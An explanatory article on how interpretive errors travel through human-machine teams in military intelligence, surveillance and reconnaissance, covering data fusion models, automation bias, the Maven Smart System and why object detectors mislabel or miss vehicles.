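# Human-machine teaming in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance: how interpretive errors travel from data fusion to operational decisions

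## What are ISR data fusion and human-machine teaming?

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the work of collecting and interpreting information about places, people and equipment to support military decisions. Aircraft, satellites, listening posts and people on the ground produce far more material than any staff can look at, and most of it means little until someone compares it with other material. Data fusion combines data or reports from several sources into one estimate of what is there and what it is doing. Software now does much of this work. It marks objects in video, matches reports and drafts summaries, and people check the results, correct them or simply pass them on. People and software form a human-machine team when each does part of the same interpretive task and depends on the other's output.

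Some of these arrangements are teams only in a loose sense. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) reserves the word "agent" for people and for machines that can choose a course of action in new circumstances, and counts everything that delivers a predictable service as a sensor or a tool. By that standard a detector, which is software that marks and labels objects in sensor data, is usually a tool. But an analyst who looks only where the detector has drawn a box still depends on it for part of the search.

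Either the human or the machine can introduce an interpretive error, a wrong or misleading statement of what the data mean. Error propagation occurs when such an error reaches later steps, where someone may catch it, pass it on or make it look more certain than it was.

### One truck, from camera to commander

Suppose an MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, is filming a road outside a town when a truck pulls up beside a low building. A crew on the ground points the camera, usually because a staff has asked for coverage of that road, and the sensor turns light or heat into a stream of numbers. Before anyone identifies what the video shows, software decodes and steadies it, stamps each frame with a time and works out which patch of ground each pixel shows.

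Interpretation begins with labelling. A detector draws a box round the vehicle and labels it "military truck" with a score, say 0.83. An analyst at a ground station looks at the same frames and confirms the label, changes it, or accepts it with little scrutiny. In the United States, this analyst probably works in a network of sites that receives data from the Reaper, the RQ-4 Global Hawk and the U-2, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System*. Air Combat Command's fact sheet of the same name (2025) adds that some sites handle several kinds of intelligence and others mainly signals intelligence.

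The next step is to combine the truck sighting with other reports. Ten minutes earlier, a receiver picked up a radio transmission from somewhere within a few hundred metres. A villager told a patrol yesterday that fuel arrives at the building. Someone has posted a photograph of a similar truck online. Software, an analyst or the two in turn must align these reports in place and time, decide which ones concern the same truck, and then estimate what the truck is doing. The second of these tasks, which engineers call association, is the riskiest. If the radio was in a passing taxi, the estimate will rest partly on an unrelated signal. The result is a statement such as "supply truck delivering fuel to an armed group's depot", which goes well beyond "truck" and includes a depot that cannot be identified from the image alone.

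An analyst then writes the assessment, perhaps starting from a machine's draft, and says the truck is "probably" delivering fuel. An intelligence officer with one slide and less than a minute to brief the commander leaves out "probably" and says the depot took a fuel delivery this morning. The commander keeps the drone overhead, sends a patrol or does nothing.

Armed forces have several names for this sequence. Older doctrine from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff places it within an intelligence cycle that runs from planning and direction through collection and production to evaluation. The steps that turn raw data into a delivered report are called processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED), where exploitation means extracting meaning from images or signals. In C4ISRNET's *Top Air Force intel officer* (2018), VeraLinn Jamieson, then the Air Force's top intelligence officer, declared PED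 dead, arguing that machines could do it and analysts had better things to do with the data. Her announcement was early, as Analysis and Exploitation Teams still staffed the Air Force's sites in December 2025.

US Army doctrine describes the same progression in terms of content. In Pfaff's (2026) summary in *Fighting with Data*, data become information when someone puts them in context, information becomes knowledge when someone analyses what it implies for an operation, and knowledge becomes understanding when it lets a commander grasp the situation and act. Each step adds something that no sensor recorded, so an interpretive error can enter at any of them.

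The reports about the truck cover the main kinds of source. Imagery, which includes video, infrared and radar pictures, shows a vehicle's position and shape but seldom who owns it or why it stopped. Signals intelligence, the interception of radio, telephone and radar emissions, can locate a transmitter and sometimes yields the words spoken, though someone else may be using the phone. Human reports can include things that cameras do not record. Hall (2012), in *Multisource information fusion for critical infrastructure situation awareness*, says that people can infer identity and intent, but that their reports are hard to fuse because somebody has to turn a remark about a man near a car into a quantity, judge how reliable and truthful the speaker is, and ask questions without steering the answers. Open sources, such as news, social media and commercial satellite pictures, are available to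 anyone. They are plentiful, but several posts may be copies of the same photograph.

### The JDL model of data fusion

Most writing on data fusion takes its vocabulary from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US Defense Department committee that oversaw research on defence technology. A group under the committee drew up a model of the fusion process in the 1980s. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues recalled in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (2004) that the model was meant to end confusion over what the parts of fusion were. It sorts the work into levels by the kind of thing being estimated. The model began with Levels 1 to 4, and a 1999 revision added Level 0 and widened Level 3 from threats to impacts of any kind. The levels apply to the truck as follows.

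- Level 0, signal refinement, deals with pixels and pulses: cleaning up the video and picking out a warm patch that moves as one.
- Level 1, object refinement, estimates where a single thing is, how it moves and what it is: a truck, heading north, now stationary.
- Level 2, situation refinement, estimates relations: the truck belongs with two others and is delivering to the building.
- Level 3, impact assessment, looks ahead to what may follow, for instance that the fuel will keep a nearby checkpoint running for a week.
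- Level 4, process refinement, turns back on the system's own performance and adjusts it, perhaps by moving the drone for a better angle.

The model's developers have said for years that its numbered levels need not run in order. Alan Steinberg and four colleagues, writing in the International Society of Information Fusion's *Perspectives on Information Fusion* (2023), call the word "levels" misleading and draw the functions side by side on a shared channel, so that data can pass between any of them. Level 3 can work directly from Level 1's output, as Llinas and colleagues note, and any level can run alone if it has its inputs. Higher levels can also influence lower ones. Once an analyst believes that the low building is a depot (Level 2), an ambiguous vehicle outside it starts to look like a supply truck (Level 1). Llinas and colleagues worried that such feedback makes it hard to keep conclusions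 consistent across levels. It also matters for tracing errors, because a wrong view of the situation can produce a wrong label as easily as the reverse.

The model is best understood as a common language for people who design, buy and study fusion systems. It helps them see when two problems are alike and might share a solution. It is not a blueprint for software, and Hall observes that the levels interleave and overlap in working systems. The developers are modest about the model's authority, writing "We made it up" in the International Society of Information Fusion article.

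Critics say the model accounts poorly for human work. The original diagram placed the human-computer interface outside the levels, as the outlet for finished results. In 2002 Erik Blasch and Susan Plano proposed a Level 5, user refinement, to cover the operator's work with fused information: deciding how far to trust it, choosing where to direct attention and managing the workload. In *One decade of the Data Fusion Information Group (DFIG) model*, a review of the extended model, Blasch (2015) gives the analyst tasks such as condensing data into a report and supplying context missing from the data.

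Level 5 had a mixed reception. Llinas and colleagues left it out in 2004, saying it was not yet in common use. In *Reclassifying Fusion*, a survey of the competing schemes, Passmore agrees that the human was missing but objects that the added levels turned a classification of estimation problems into something closer to a general scheme for systems engineering. In 2023, Steinberg and colleagues still showed users outside the fusion process but added that people can perform any function within it.

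That proviso answers half of the complaint, because an analyst who decides that two reports concern the same truck is doing Level 1 work, whether or not a computer could have done it. The other half still holds, because none of the levels describes one person telling another what the evidence means. Level 5, in Hall's definition, concerns how a fusion system adapts to its user's needs. In the truck example, the word "probably" was lost when one person passed the interpretation to another.

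### Words for mistakes

A detector can raise a false alarm by marking something that is not there, as when it labels a farm lorry a military truck, or it can miss something that is there. How much either error matters depends on the base rate, the share of examined objects that belong to the class sought. In a hypothetical case, a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are military trucks, so the base rate is 2%. It marks 90% of the military trucks and wrongly marks 5% of the other vehicles.

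| | Military truck | Other vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector marks it | 18 | 49 (false alarms) | 67 |
| Detector does not mark it | 2 (misses) | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 marks are right, about 27%. In a vehicle park where half of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same detector would produce 450 correct marks and 25 false alarms, so about 95% of its marks would be right.

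Many detectors also attach a confidence score to each output, commonly a number between 0 and 1. The score is calibrated if outputs scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Calibration describes many outputs together, so nobody can check it against one truck. It also may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. A developer who set the scores in the vehicle park could correctly give the average mark a score of 0.95. If nobody adjusted the scores for the road outside the town, marks with that score would be right about a quarter of the time there.

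Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong output, or overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. Accepting a wrong output is an error of commission. For example, an analyst might report a military truck because the machine applied that label, although the image shows a bus. Overlooking a problem is an error of omission, as when an analyst looks only at the boxes the detector has drawn and misses an unmarked truck under the trees. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's output when following it would be better. An analyst who has seen one absurd label may ignore later labels that are correct.

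A single case seldom shows whether a person relies on a machine too much or too little. If a machine is right 95 times in 100, someone who accepts every output will accept five errors, but may still do better than a colleague who overrules it on hunches. Judging reliance takes experiments that compare the results with what the person and the machine would each have done alone. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks calls automation bias well documented and is particularly concerned with language models, whose articulate recommendations with exact coordinates may lead people to defer too much. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Air Force, advises analysts to learn the limits of a system's training data so they can anticipate where it will fail. This is sensible advice against both over-reliance and under-reliance,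 because it gives analysts a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

### Faults, errors and bad decisions

An interpretive error occurs when the equipment works but its data are misinterpreted, as when a bus is reported as a military truck. This differs from a sensor fault, in which the data are wrong before anyone interprets them, as when a defective navigation unit places a truck 300 metres from its true position. It also differs from a bad decision based on good information, as when a commander receives a correct assessment that warns of mines on a road and needlessly sends a patrol down it.

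These categories overlap. An unnoticed sensor fault becomes an interpretive error when someone relies on the faulty data to write that a truck is parked at a school. Old data can cause similar errors, because a record that described a building correctly five years ago may be wrong now. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on a class of software that includes the Maven Smart System, warns that corrupt or outdated data can pass directly into decisions to use force even where a human remains formally in control.

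Outcomes are a poor guide to which kind of failure occurred. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful one may rest on a spurious correlation. A patrol that finds fuel in the low building has not shown that the truck delivered it. Pfaff borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, such as an enemy's intent, which more data may never settle. The type of truck is a puzzle, and a second analyst can recheck the footage. The driver's reason for coming is closer to a mystery, and an error about it may never be discovered.

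## How do analysts and machines divide the interpretive work?

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits jobs like an analyst's into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function separately and to a different degree. The paper's ten-point scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone and ignoring the person. Even neighbouring levels can differ a good deal in practice, since at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time.

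| Function | ISR tasks | Mostly human | Mostly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Pointing sensors, sorting what they send back | An operator steers the camera along the road | Software chooses which clips reach the analyst |
| Analysing it | Labelling objects, matching reports, summarising | An analyst identifies the truck from the footage | Software labels the truck, links it to a radio signal and drafts "fuel delivery" |
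| Choosing | Deciding where to look next or which assessment to adopt | An officer compares the options unaided | Software ranks the options or offers only one |
| Acting | Moving the drone, sending the report, updating a database | An operator enters the new course | Software sends the report to everyone cleared to read it |

The degree of automation matters even when software only sorts video. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that highlighting keeps the raw data in view, while filtering may not. If software highlights a clip that shows a truck, the analyst can still see the other clips, whereas a filter shows only what it has selected. If the filter drops the wrong clip, nobody later in the process has any reason to suspect the error.

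"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) accepts heavy automation of information acquisition and analysis, provided the system is reliable, but advises caution in automating high-risk decisions. That advice is harder to apply in intelligence work, where automated analysis can take away much of a person's control over a decision that is formally theirs. Once software has reported that a truck is delivering fuel to an armed group's depot, for example, the officer deciding how to respond has fewer options than the footage alone would have left open.

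Other human-factors researchers doubt that the scheme predicts how well people will perform. Replying to a commentary by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models based on human information processing may describe operators in complex systems badly, and that the models' predictions often differ from what happens in real settings. The four functions are still a convenient way to ask who does what, but they are a poor basis for forecasting how many errors a given division of labour will let through.

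### Who looks first

Two systems with the same level of automation can expose different errors. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) observe that such levels usually depend on sequence (whether the machine's suggestion arrives before or after the person has formed a view) and initiative (whether the machine proceeds until someone stops it or waits for an instruction).

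In one common arrangement, the machine screens the data and a person checks what it marks. The hypothetical detector examined 1,000 vehicles, marked 67 of them and missed two of the 20 military trucks. An analyst who reviews the 67 marked vehicles can reject all 49 false alarms, but even a flawless analyst finds only 18 of the 20 trucks, because the other two are among the 933 vehicles that no one reviews. Spot-checking a random sample of 100 unmarked vehicles has only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of the missed trucks.

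Machine screening is attractive because it saves labour. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. The figure appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. With that many images, those a machine doesn't screen would often go unexamined.

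Routine confirmation can also change how people interpret what a machine flags. Hart (2020), in *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems*, describes a spectral sensor that flags unusual objects or activity for an analyst to review. If commanders habitually order strikes on what it flags, Hart argues, people may start to treat an anomaly detector as a threat detector, although the sensor has not changed. Hart, an Air Force major, presents this as a plausible scenario and gives no measurements.

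Alternatively, the person and the machine can judge separately, and someone then compares their answers. Suppose an analyst goes through the same 1,000 vehicles without seeing the detector's marks, finds 18 of the military trucks and wrongly marks ten other vehicles. Say the detector also marked 17 of those trucks and three of those other vehicles. The two lists then disagree about 55 vehicles. A careful third look at the 55 would remove 53 false alarms and recover a truck that the detector had missed. It would not catch the three vehicles that both wrongly marked or the one truck that both overlooked. The analyst has to examine 1,000 vehicles instead of 67, so this method suits tests of a detector, or a handful of very important cases, better than a day's video.

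Language models have popularized a different arrangement, in which the machine drafts and a person edits. An editor can easily catch errors on the page, such as the wrong village or a date that conflicts with another report, but omissions are harder to notice. For example, a villager who said that fuel arrives at a building may also have admitted to not having seen a delivery. If the draft leaves out that admission, the sentence still reads well, and only someone who opens the original report will notice. An editor who checks every sentence against the original reports saves little time.

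### The Maven Smart System

The largest current example, the Maven Smart System, combines screening with drafting. It is the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, and it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring machine learning to military users, starting with drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the leading role and built the map-based interface, while other companies supplied many of the detectors.

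Early detectors could make only crude distinctions. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on Project Maven, recalled that Microsoft at one point abandoned finer categories and used only two, people and vehicles. Practised video screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the algorithms could not, and they sometimes had as little as three pixels to work with. Using broader categories improves a detector's score because the labels are easier to get right, but it leaves whoever reads them to work out what kind of person or vehicle was detected. Manson says the algorithms improved later, especially during American support for Ukraine from 2022.

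In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to Manson's reporting as cited by CSIS. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives a figure of more than 179 by May 2026. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box round each possible target, and users check the labels. The same interface ranks the aircraft or units available for a task and lets the user give the order. Maven therefore supports all four functions, but a person formally makes the choice.

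People used to combine much of the data by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that people had once spent 97% of their time getting the data together and about 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described staff moving detections between eight or nine separate systems. Using a single system removes both the risk of copying a coordinate wrongly during a transfer and the chance that the person handling the item might notice something odd.

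It also lets an error reach more people. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. That month, ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also finding uses for Maven in logistics, force readiness and budgeting.

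Language models arrived later than the detectors. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to put Claude, a model made by Anthropic, on classified networks, and Claude went on to power Maven's language functions. CSIS lists tools for analysing uploaded documents and for building assistants that draw on an organisation's own data. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also process thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Those patterns depend on the detectors' labels. If a detector marks every farm lorry near a building as a military truck, the language model receives what looks like evidence of a busy depot.

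The model that writes the drafts may also change. CSIS reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 after a dispute over contract terms. The designation obliged vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic challenged it in court. An analyst who has learned where one model's drafts tend to go wrong would have to learn this again for its replacement.

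#### How much faster, and with how many people?

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's account of an interview with Manson. CSIS cites an apparently matching claim of a fivefold gain in speed, from an anonymous official in Manson's book. This adds little support, because both figures came through Manson and may have started with the same official. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) gives a different figure, 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Processing a target may not be the same as recommending one. None of these sources reports what share of the targets or recommendations was correct.

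Five thousand items a day is one every 17 seconds. A hypothetical team of 20, sharing the items equally over two 12-hour shifts and working on nothing else, would have just under three minutes to check each one. Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic, was persuaded, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item. CSIS, by contrast, says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. CSIS offers no measurement of rigour, however, and one targeter's experience is not enough to settle the question.

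The figure of 20 people in that sum comes from a widely repeated comparison. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the Iraq war that began in 2003. The corps needed roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier one.

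The comparison is between a series of exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, and a war. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, but they were studying how the Army had acquired and developed the software. The study does not define "performance", give an error rate or explain exactly who counts towards the 20, although company engineers worked alongside the soldiers and at least 21 firms contributed to the system. The comparison is reasonable evidence that far fewer people can now move a similar amount of work through a targeting cell, but it does not show how many identifications were right.

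Probasco describes people correcting the machine, such as soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. In both cases someone could see the decline, but users have much less to notice when a detector starts to miss vehicles without any obvious sign.

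### What working analysts report

Publicity about Maven focuses on volume, but researchers who talk to analysts hear more about context and trust. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) consulted people with a stake in British national security for *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to a summary by UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, the report found machine learning valuable for triage (sorting material by priority) but warned that how analysts handle a model's output depends heavily on their working environment. Explanations of models tended to be mathematical, which may suit a data scientist but not an analyst or an oversight body. CETaS wanted developers to involve analysts in building and testing the tools.

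According to the foreword to CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), questions of bias, robustness and source validation in producing and assessing intelligence apply to AI as much as to older sources. An analyst would ask how a human informant came to know something, and a detector's label deserves the same question.

Triage may have a drawback that appears only later. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six defence intelligence analysts using cognitive task analysis, a method for drawing out the thinking behind experts' work. The analysts, whose fields included cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups, each talked through one memorable task from start to finish. Their routine reading of reports had taught them what was normal in their field, and they relied on that knowledge to spot something unusual,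 decide what to look into and judge what a customer would want to know.

The researchers concluded that software for extracting names and places from reports into a database could spare analysts the reading, but also deprive them of the experience that makes them good at the rest of the job. They did not test such software, and they studied only six people. But the same concern applies wherever a person confirms a machine's labels, because catching errors takes knowledge that the person may no longer gain from the work. Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Visual Analytics*, suggest that teaming pushes analysts towards more mentally demanding tasks than they are used to, so analysts might have to make harder judgments with less practice.

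Dorton and Harper (2022) asked people in intelligence work to recall incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. Participants most often mentioned the tool's performance and whether they could understand its output. Most incidents involved more than one factor. Other people's dealings with the tool, as developers or as users of its results, also affected trust.

MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, quotes one participant who spent hours a day combing through reports, struggled to find anything relevant and so used the system less. Another user in the same document says that what would raise trust is "not even the algorithm" but a sleeker interface. A better interface may well make errors easier to find, but it does not make the underlying output more accurate. The incidents users remember can show why they trusted a tool, but not whether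 that trust was justified.

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), an earlier MITRE publication, turns concerns like these into requirements. It sorts the research it reviews into ten themes, several of which describe what each partner needs to see of the other. For the truck, these themes would mean something like the following.

- Observability: the analyst can see which frames and reports led to the label "military truck", and what the software is working on now.
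- Predictability: the analyst can tell what the software will do next, for instance that it is about to move the camera away.
- Directing attention: the software points out a relevant change, such as a second vehicle arriving.
- Common ground: analyst and software work from the same goals and assumptions, so that if the analyst stops believing the building is a depot, the software stops treating it as one.
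- Calibrated trust: the software shows its sources and limits, perhaps that it performs badly on infrared video at night.
- Directability: the analyst can stop the software, redirect it or overrule it.

The remaining themes cover comparing alternative solutions, adapting to surprises, presenting information clearly and involving users in design. By this standard, the targeter clicking "accept" had directability, at least formally, but very little observability. Common ground is also easy to lose when information has to pass from the analyst to the machine. If an analyst corrects a label in an email but never in the system, every later step uses the old label.

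### Is it a team?

CSET's *Trusted Partners* describes a US military vision in which intelligent machines work as trusted partners to human operators, combining the machine's strengths with human judgement and creativity. Critics think this language makes an arrangement in which a person supervises a machine, often with little time or information, sound better than it is. The National Academies' distinction between agents and tools partly supports the critics, since most detectors count as tools.

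Defending "teaming" does not require treating the machine as a colleague. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) argue that because person and machine depend on each other to finish the task, designers must support that dependence as carefully as they make buttons easy to find. They derived fourteen design rules from 120 articles, then revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, first eight people and then thirteen. Under one rule, displays should show current data beside past values and expectations; under another, designers should make the technology defer to people. The practitioners used the rules to assess existing technologies and commented on the wording. The study did not measure whether designs that follow the rules lead to fewer errors.

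Wilson and colleagues object that phrases such as "human in the loop" reassure the public without revealing what the person can see, when the person can intervene, or whether intervening changes anything. The same objection applies to "team". They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. That is a demanding standard, because a combination can improve on the unaided analyst and still fall short of the machine. Still, the finding challenges the expectation that pairing different strengths will produce teamwork. The combinations lost performance in decision tasks and gained it in creation tasks. A machine-drafted assessment involves both, because writing the text is a creation task and judging whether it is true is a decision task.

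The critics have the stronger case where Maven's users quickly accept or reject boxes. Calling this inspection work "teamwork" makes it easier to overlook that the inspector never sees the vehicles the detector left unmarked. "Teamwork" fits better when an analyst questions a draft, changes an assumption and has the software search again. Staffs could find out which kind of work they have by recording how often people change the machine's output and how often the change is right. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys of how often people override AI or go along with it. Neither CSIS nor Probasco gives such a figure for Maven.

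## Why do detectors mislabel what they see?

A detector calculates its labels from pixels in several steps. The software first resizes the frame, often to a square a few hundred pixels wide. A neural network trained on many thousands of labelled pictures then measures edges, textures and shapes, and uses these measures to propose boxes that may contain objects. It scores each box for every class on a list, such as car, bus or truck. The software labels each box with its highest-scoring class, drops boxes that score below a threshold, usually deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, and displays the rest.

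If the threshold is 0.5, a truck that scores 0.49 gets no box, and nothing on the screen distinguishes this near miss from bare ground. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that missed objects have no confidence score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) adds that detectors give no probability that an unmarked area is really empty, so the only scores an analyst can check are those on the boxes.

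### Weather, angle and resolution

Resizing alone can make a detector miss or mislabel an object. If software shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels across to 640, a truck 60 pixels long becomes 20 pixels long, and the features that separate a fuel tanker from a missile launcher may blur into one bright bar. Developers can cut the frame into tiles and run the detector on each, but this takes more computing. Flying higher also makes the truck smaller in the image, and it changes the viewing angle. Most public training pictures show vehicles from the side, with wheels and windows, while a drone's camera may show little more than roofs.

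In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military scenes containing tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people. A European defence project filmed the scenes from the air at a military site in France and from the ground in Norway, partly in snow or rain or through trees. The footage is not public, so the detectors could not have been trained on it.

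Their measure is average precision. To calculate it, evaluators rank a detector's boxes from the highest score to the lowest and work down the list, noting at each point the precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, so a detector gets 100% only if it finds every object before raising a false alarm. A box counts as right if the area it shares with the true outline is at least half of the area the two cover together.

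| Test images | Best detector as supplied | Best after extra training on civilian drone images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.3% | 27.3% |
| From the air | 18.7% | 27.1% |
| From the ground | 29.7% | 21.9% |

Small objects, covering less than 32 by 32 pixels, were the hardest. On a measure that also demands closer overlaps, the best result was 8.1% for small objects and 58.9% for large ones.

Part of that gap comes from the measure. Shifting a box 20 pixels square by five pixels sideways and five down reduces its overlap with the true outline to 0.39, which counts as a failure. The same shift leaves a box 200 pixels square with an overlap of 0.91. An analyst would find either box good enough. Liezenga and colleagues similarly note that some boxes around tanks scored lower for leaving out the gun barrel, although the detector had found the vehicle.

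The figures also do not cover fielded systems, whose developers presumably train them on military images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial, but they did not train a detector that way, so the size of the benefit remains unknown.

Their results cannot separate the effect of weather from that of camera angle either, because all the aerial frames came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway. Driving research offers cleaner comparisons, such as the same street scenes with and without artificial fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that when conditions change, detectors get worse mainly by missing objects. For overhead images, *REOBench* (2025) reports noticeable drops in performance under twelve kinds of image corruption, though it tested only optical images, not radar. Bad weather therefore tends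 to leave fewer boxes on the analyst's screen, as a quiet road would.

### Places unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the pictures a detector was trained on and those it processes in use. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes near shifts, such as the same scene and sensor through cloud, from far ones, such as a new region or a different sensor. A detector trained on desert pictures may depend on the hard shadow a truck casts on pale sand, though nobody intended it to, and may miss the truck on wet tarmac.

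Extra training sometimes helps with only some kinds of images. Training with civilian drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs raised Liezenga and colleagues' best aerial result by more than eight percentage points but lowered their best ground-level result by nearly as much. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses image-generating models to narrow the gap between the original setting and a new one. The team, which includes the US Army Research Laboratory, reports gains in average precision of 4 to 23% over training on the original setting alone. These gains also give a rough idea of how much worse a detector performs in a new setting without adaptation.

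Developers do not always look for such losses. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines from drones and ground vehicles, warns that detectors may do well on familiar scenes but fail on new soil, light or clutter, and that few studies of mine detection test for this. Failures are even harder to explain, because a new region often brings a different season and sensor. *RSPDBench* (2026) notes that existing tests of such shifts typically vary several factors at once.

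An ordinary display does not show when incoming images stop resembling the detector's training data. The detector keeps drawing boxes in the same colours and with similar scores. Separate software can compare incoming images with the training set and raise a warning when they no longer match. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested such tools for both speed and effectiveness, since a warning is of little use after the report has gone out. Even a prompt warning does not show which boxes are wrong, so the analyst has reason to distrust all of them.

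### Decoys, look-alikes and missing labels

Detectors would mislabel some objects even in clear weather and with ideal training data. An inflatable launcher can have the outline and colours of a real one, so the label "launcher" fits the image even though no real launcher is there. The analyst still sees a steady bounding box with a high confidence score.

Wrecks can have the same effect. *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994), a study for the US Army and NASA, placed rocks, dead trees, destroyed vehicles and a cow among the live targets on a simulated battlefield. The simulated detector picked up targets and non-targets by the same random process, and the cow was as easy to detect as a tank. A sharper image would distinguish the cow from a tank, but telling a working tank from a wreck may take other evidence, such as heat or movement.

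When two classes look alike, a detector can put a box in the right place but give it the wrong label. Suppose a network scores one vehicle 0.46 for "fuel tanker" and 0.44 for "launcher". If the display shows only the top label and its score, the analyst sees "fuel tanker 0.46" and cannot tell that "launcher" scored almost as high. In video, the label may flicker as the vehicle turns, which gives the analyst some sign of the ambiguity.

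Detectors sometimes mislabel an object because they have no label for it. De Maio and Becker's simulated systems could label an object "unknown", but many detectors lack that option and can only leave the object unmarked or give it the nearest available label. Broad categories can hide these errors. Most of the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested had no label for a tank, so the researchers counted several labels, including "car", "train" and "boat", as "vehicle". A tank labelled "train" would therefore have counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge that a person would still have to judge what threat the vehicle posed.

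Open-vocabulary detectors let users type in what they want to find instead of choosing from a fixed list, but the result then depends on the wording. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of such models on farm imagery, reports that the same object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. With the threshold at 0.5, two analysts who word their prompts differently could see different objects marked in the same image.

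### How much is a score worth?

When conditions change, a detector's confidence scores can become too high or too low. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across different settings, notes that the error may vary with the class, the size of the object and the region. An analyst who has learned to lower every score slightly may therefore be lowering some that are already too low.

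Lehmann and colleagues tested how accuracy changes as overhead pictures get worse. They fitted each of 16 image models with a small classifier that gives one label to a whole picture, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the pictures at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean pictures to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. At the middle level of severity, accuracy was 15% with noise and 66% with blur.

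At the highest level, cloud covered the entire picture, so low accuracy is unsurprising. The models' confidence scores are more worrying because they stayed high. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 0.32 and 0.82, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.04 on clean pictures. An analyst who checked only low-scoring labels to save time would have missed most of the errors.

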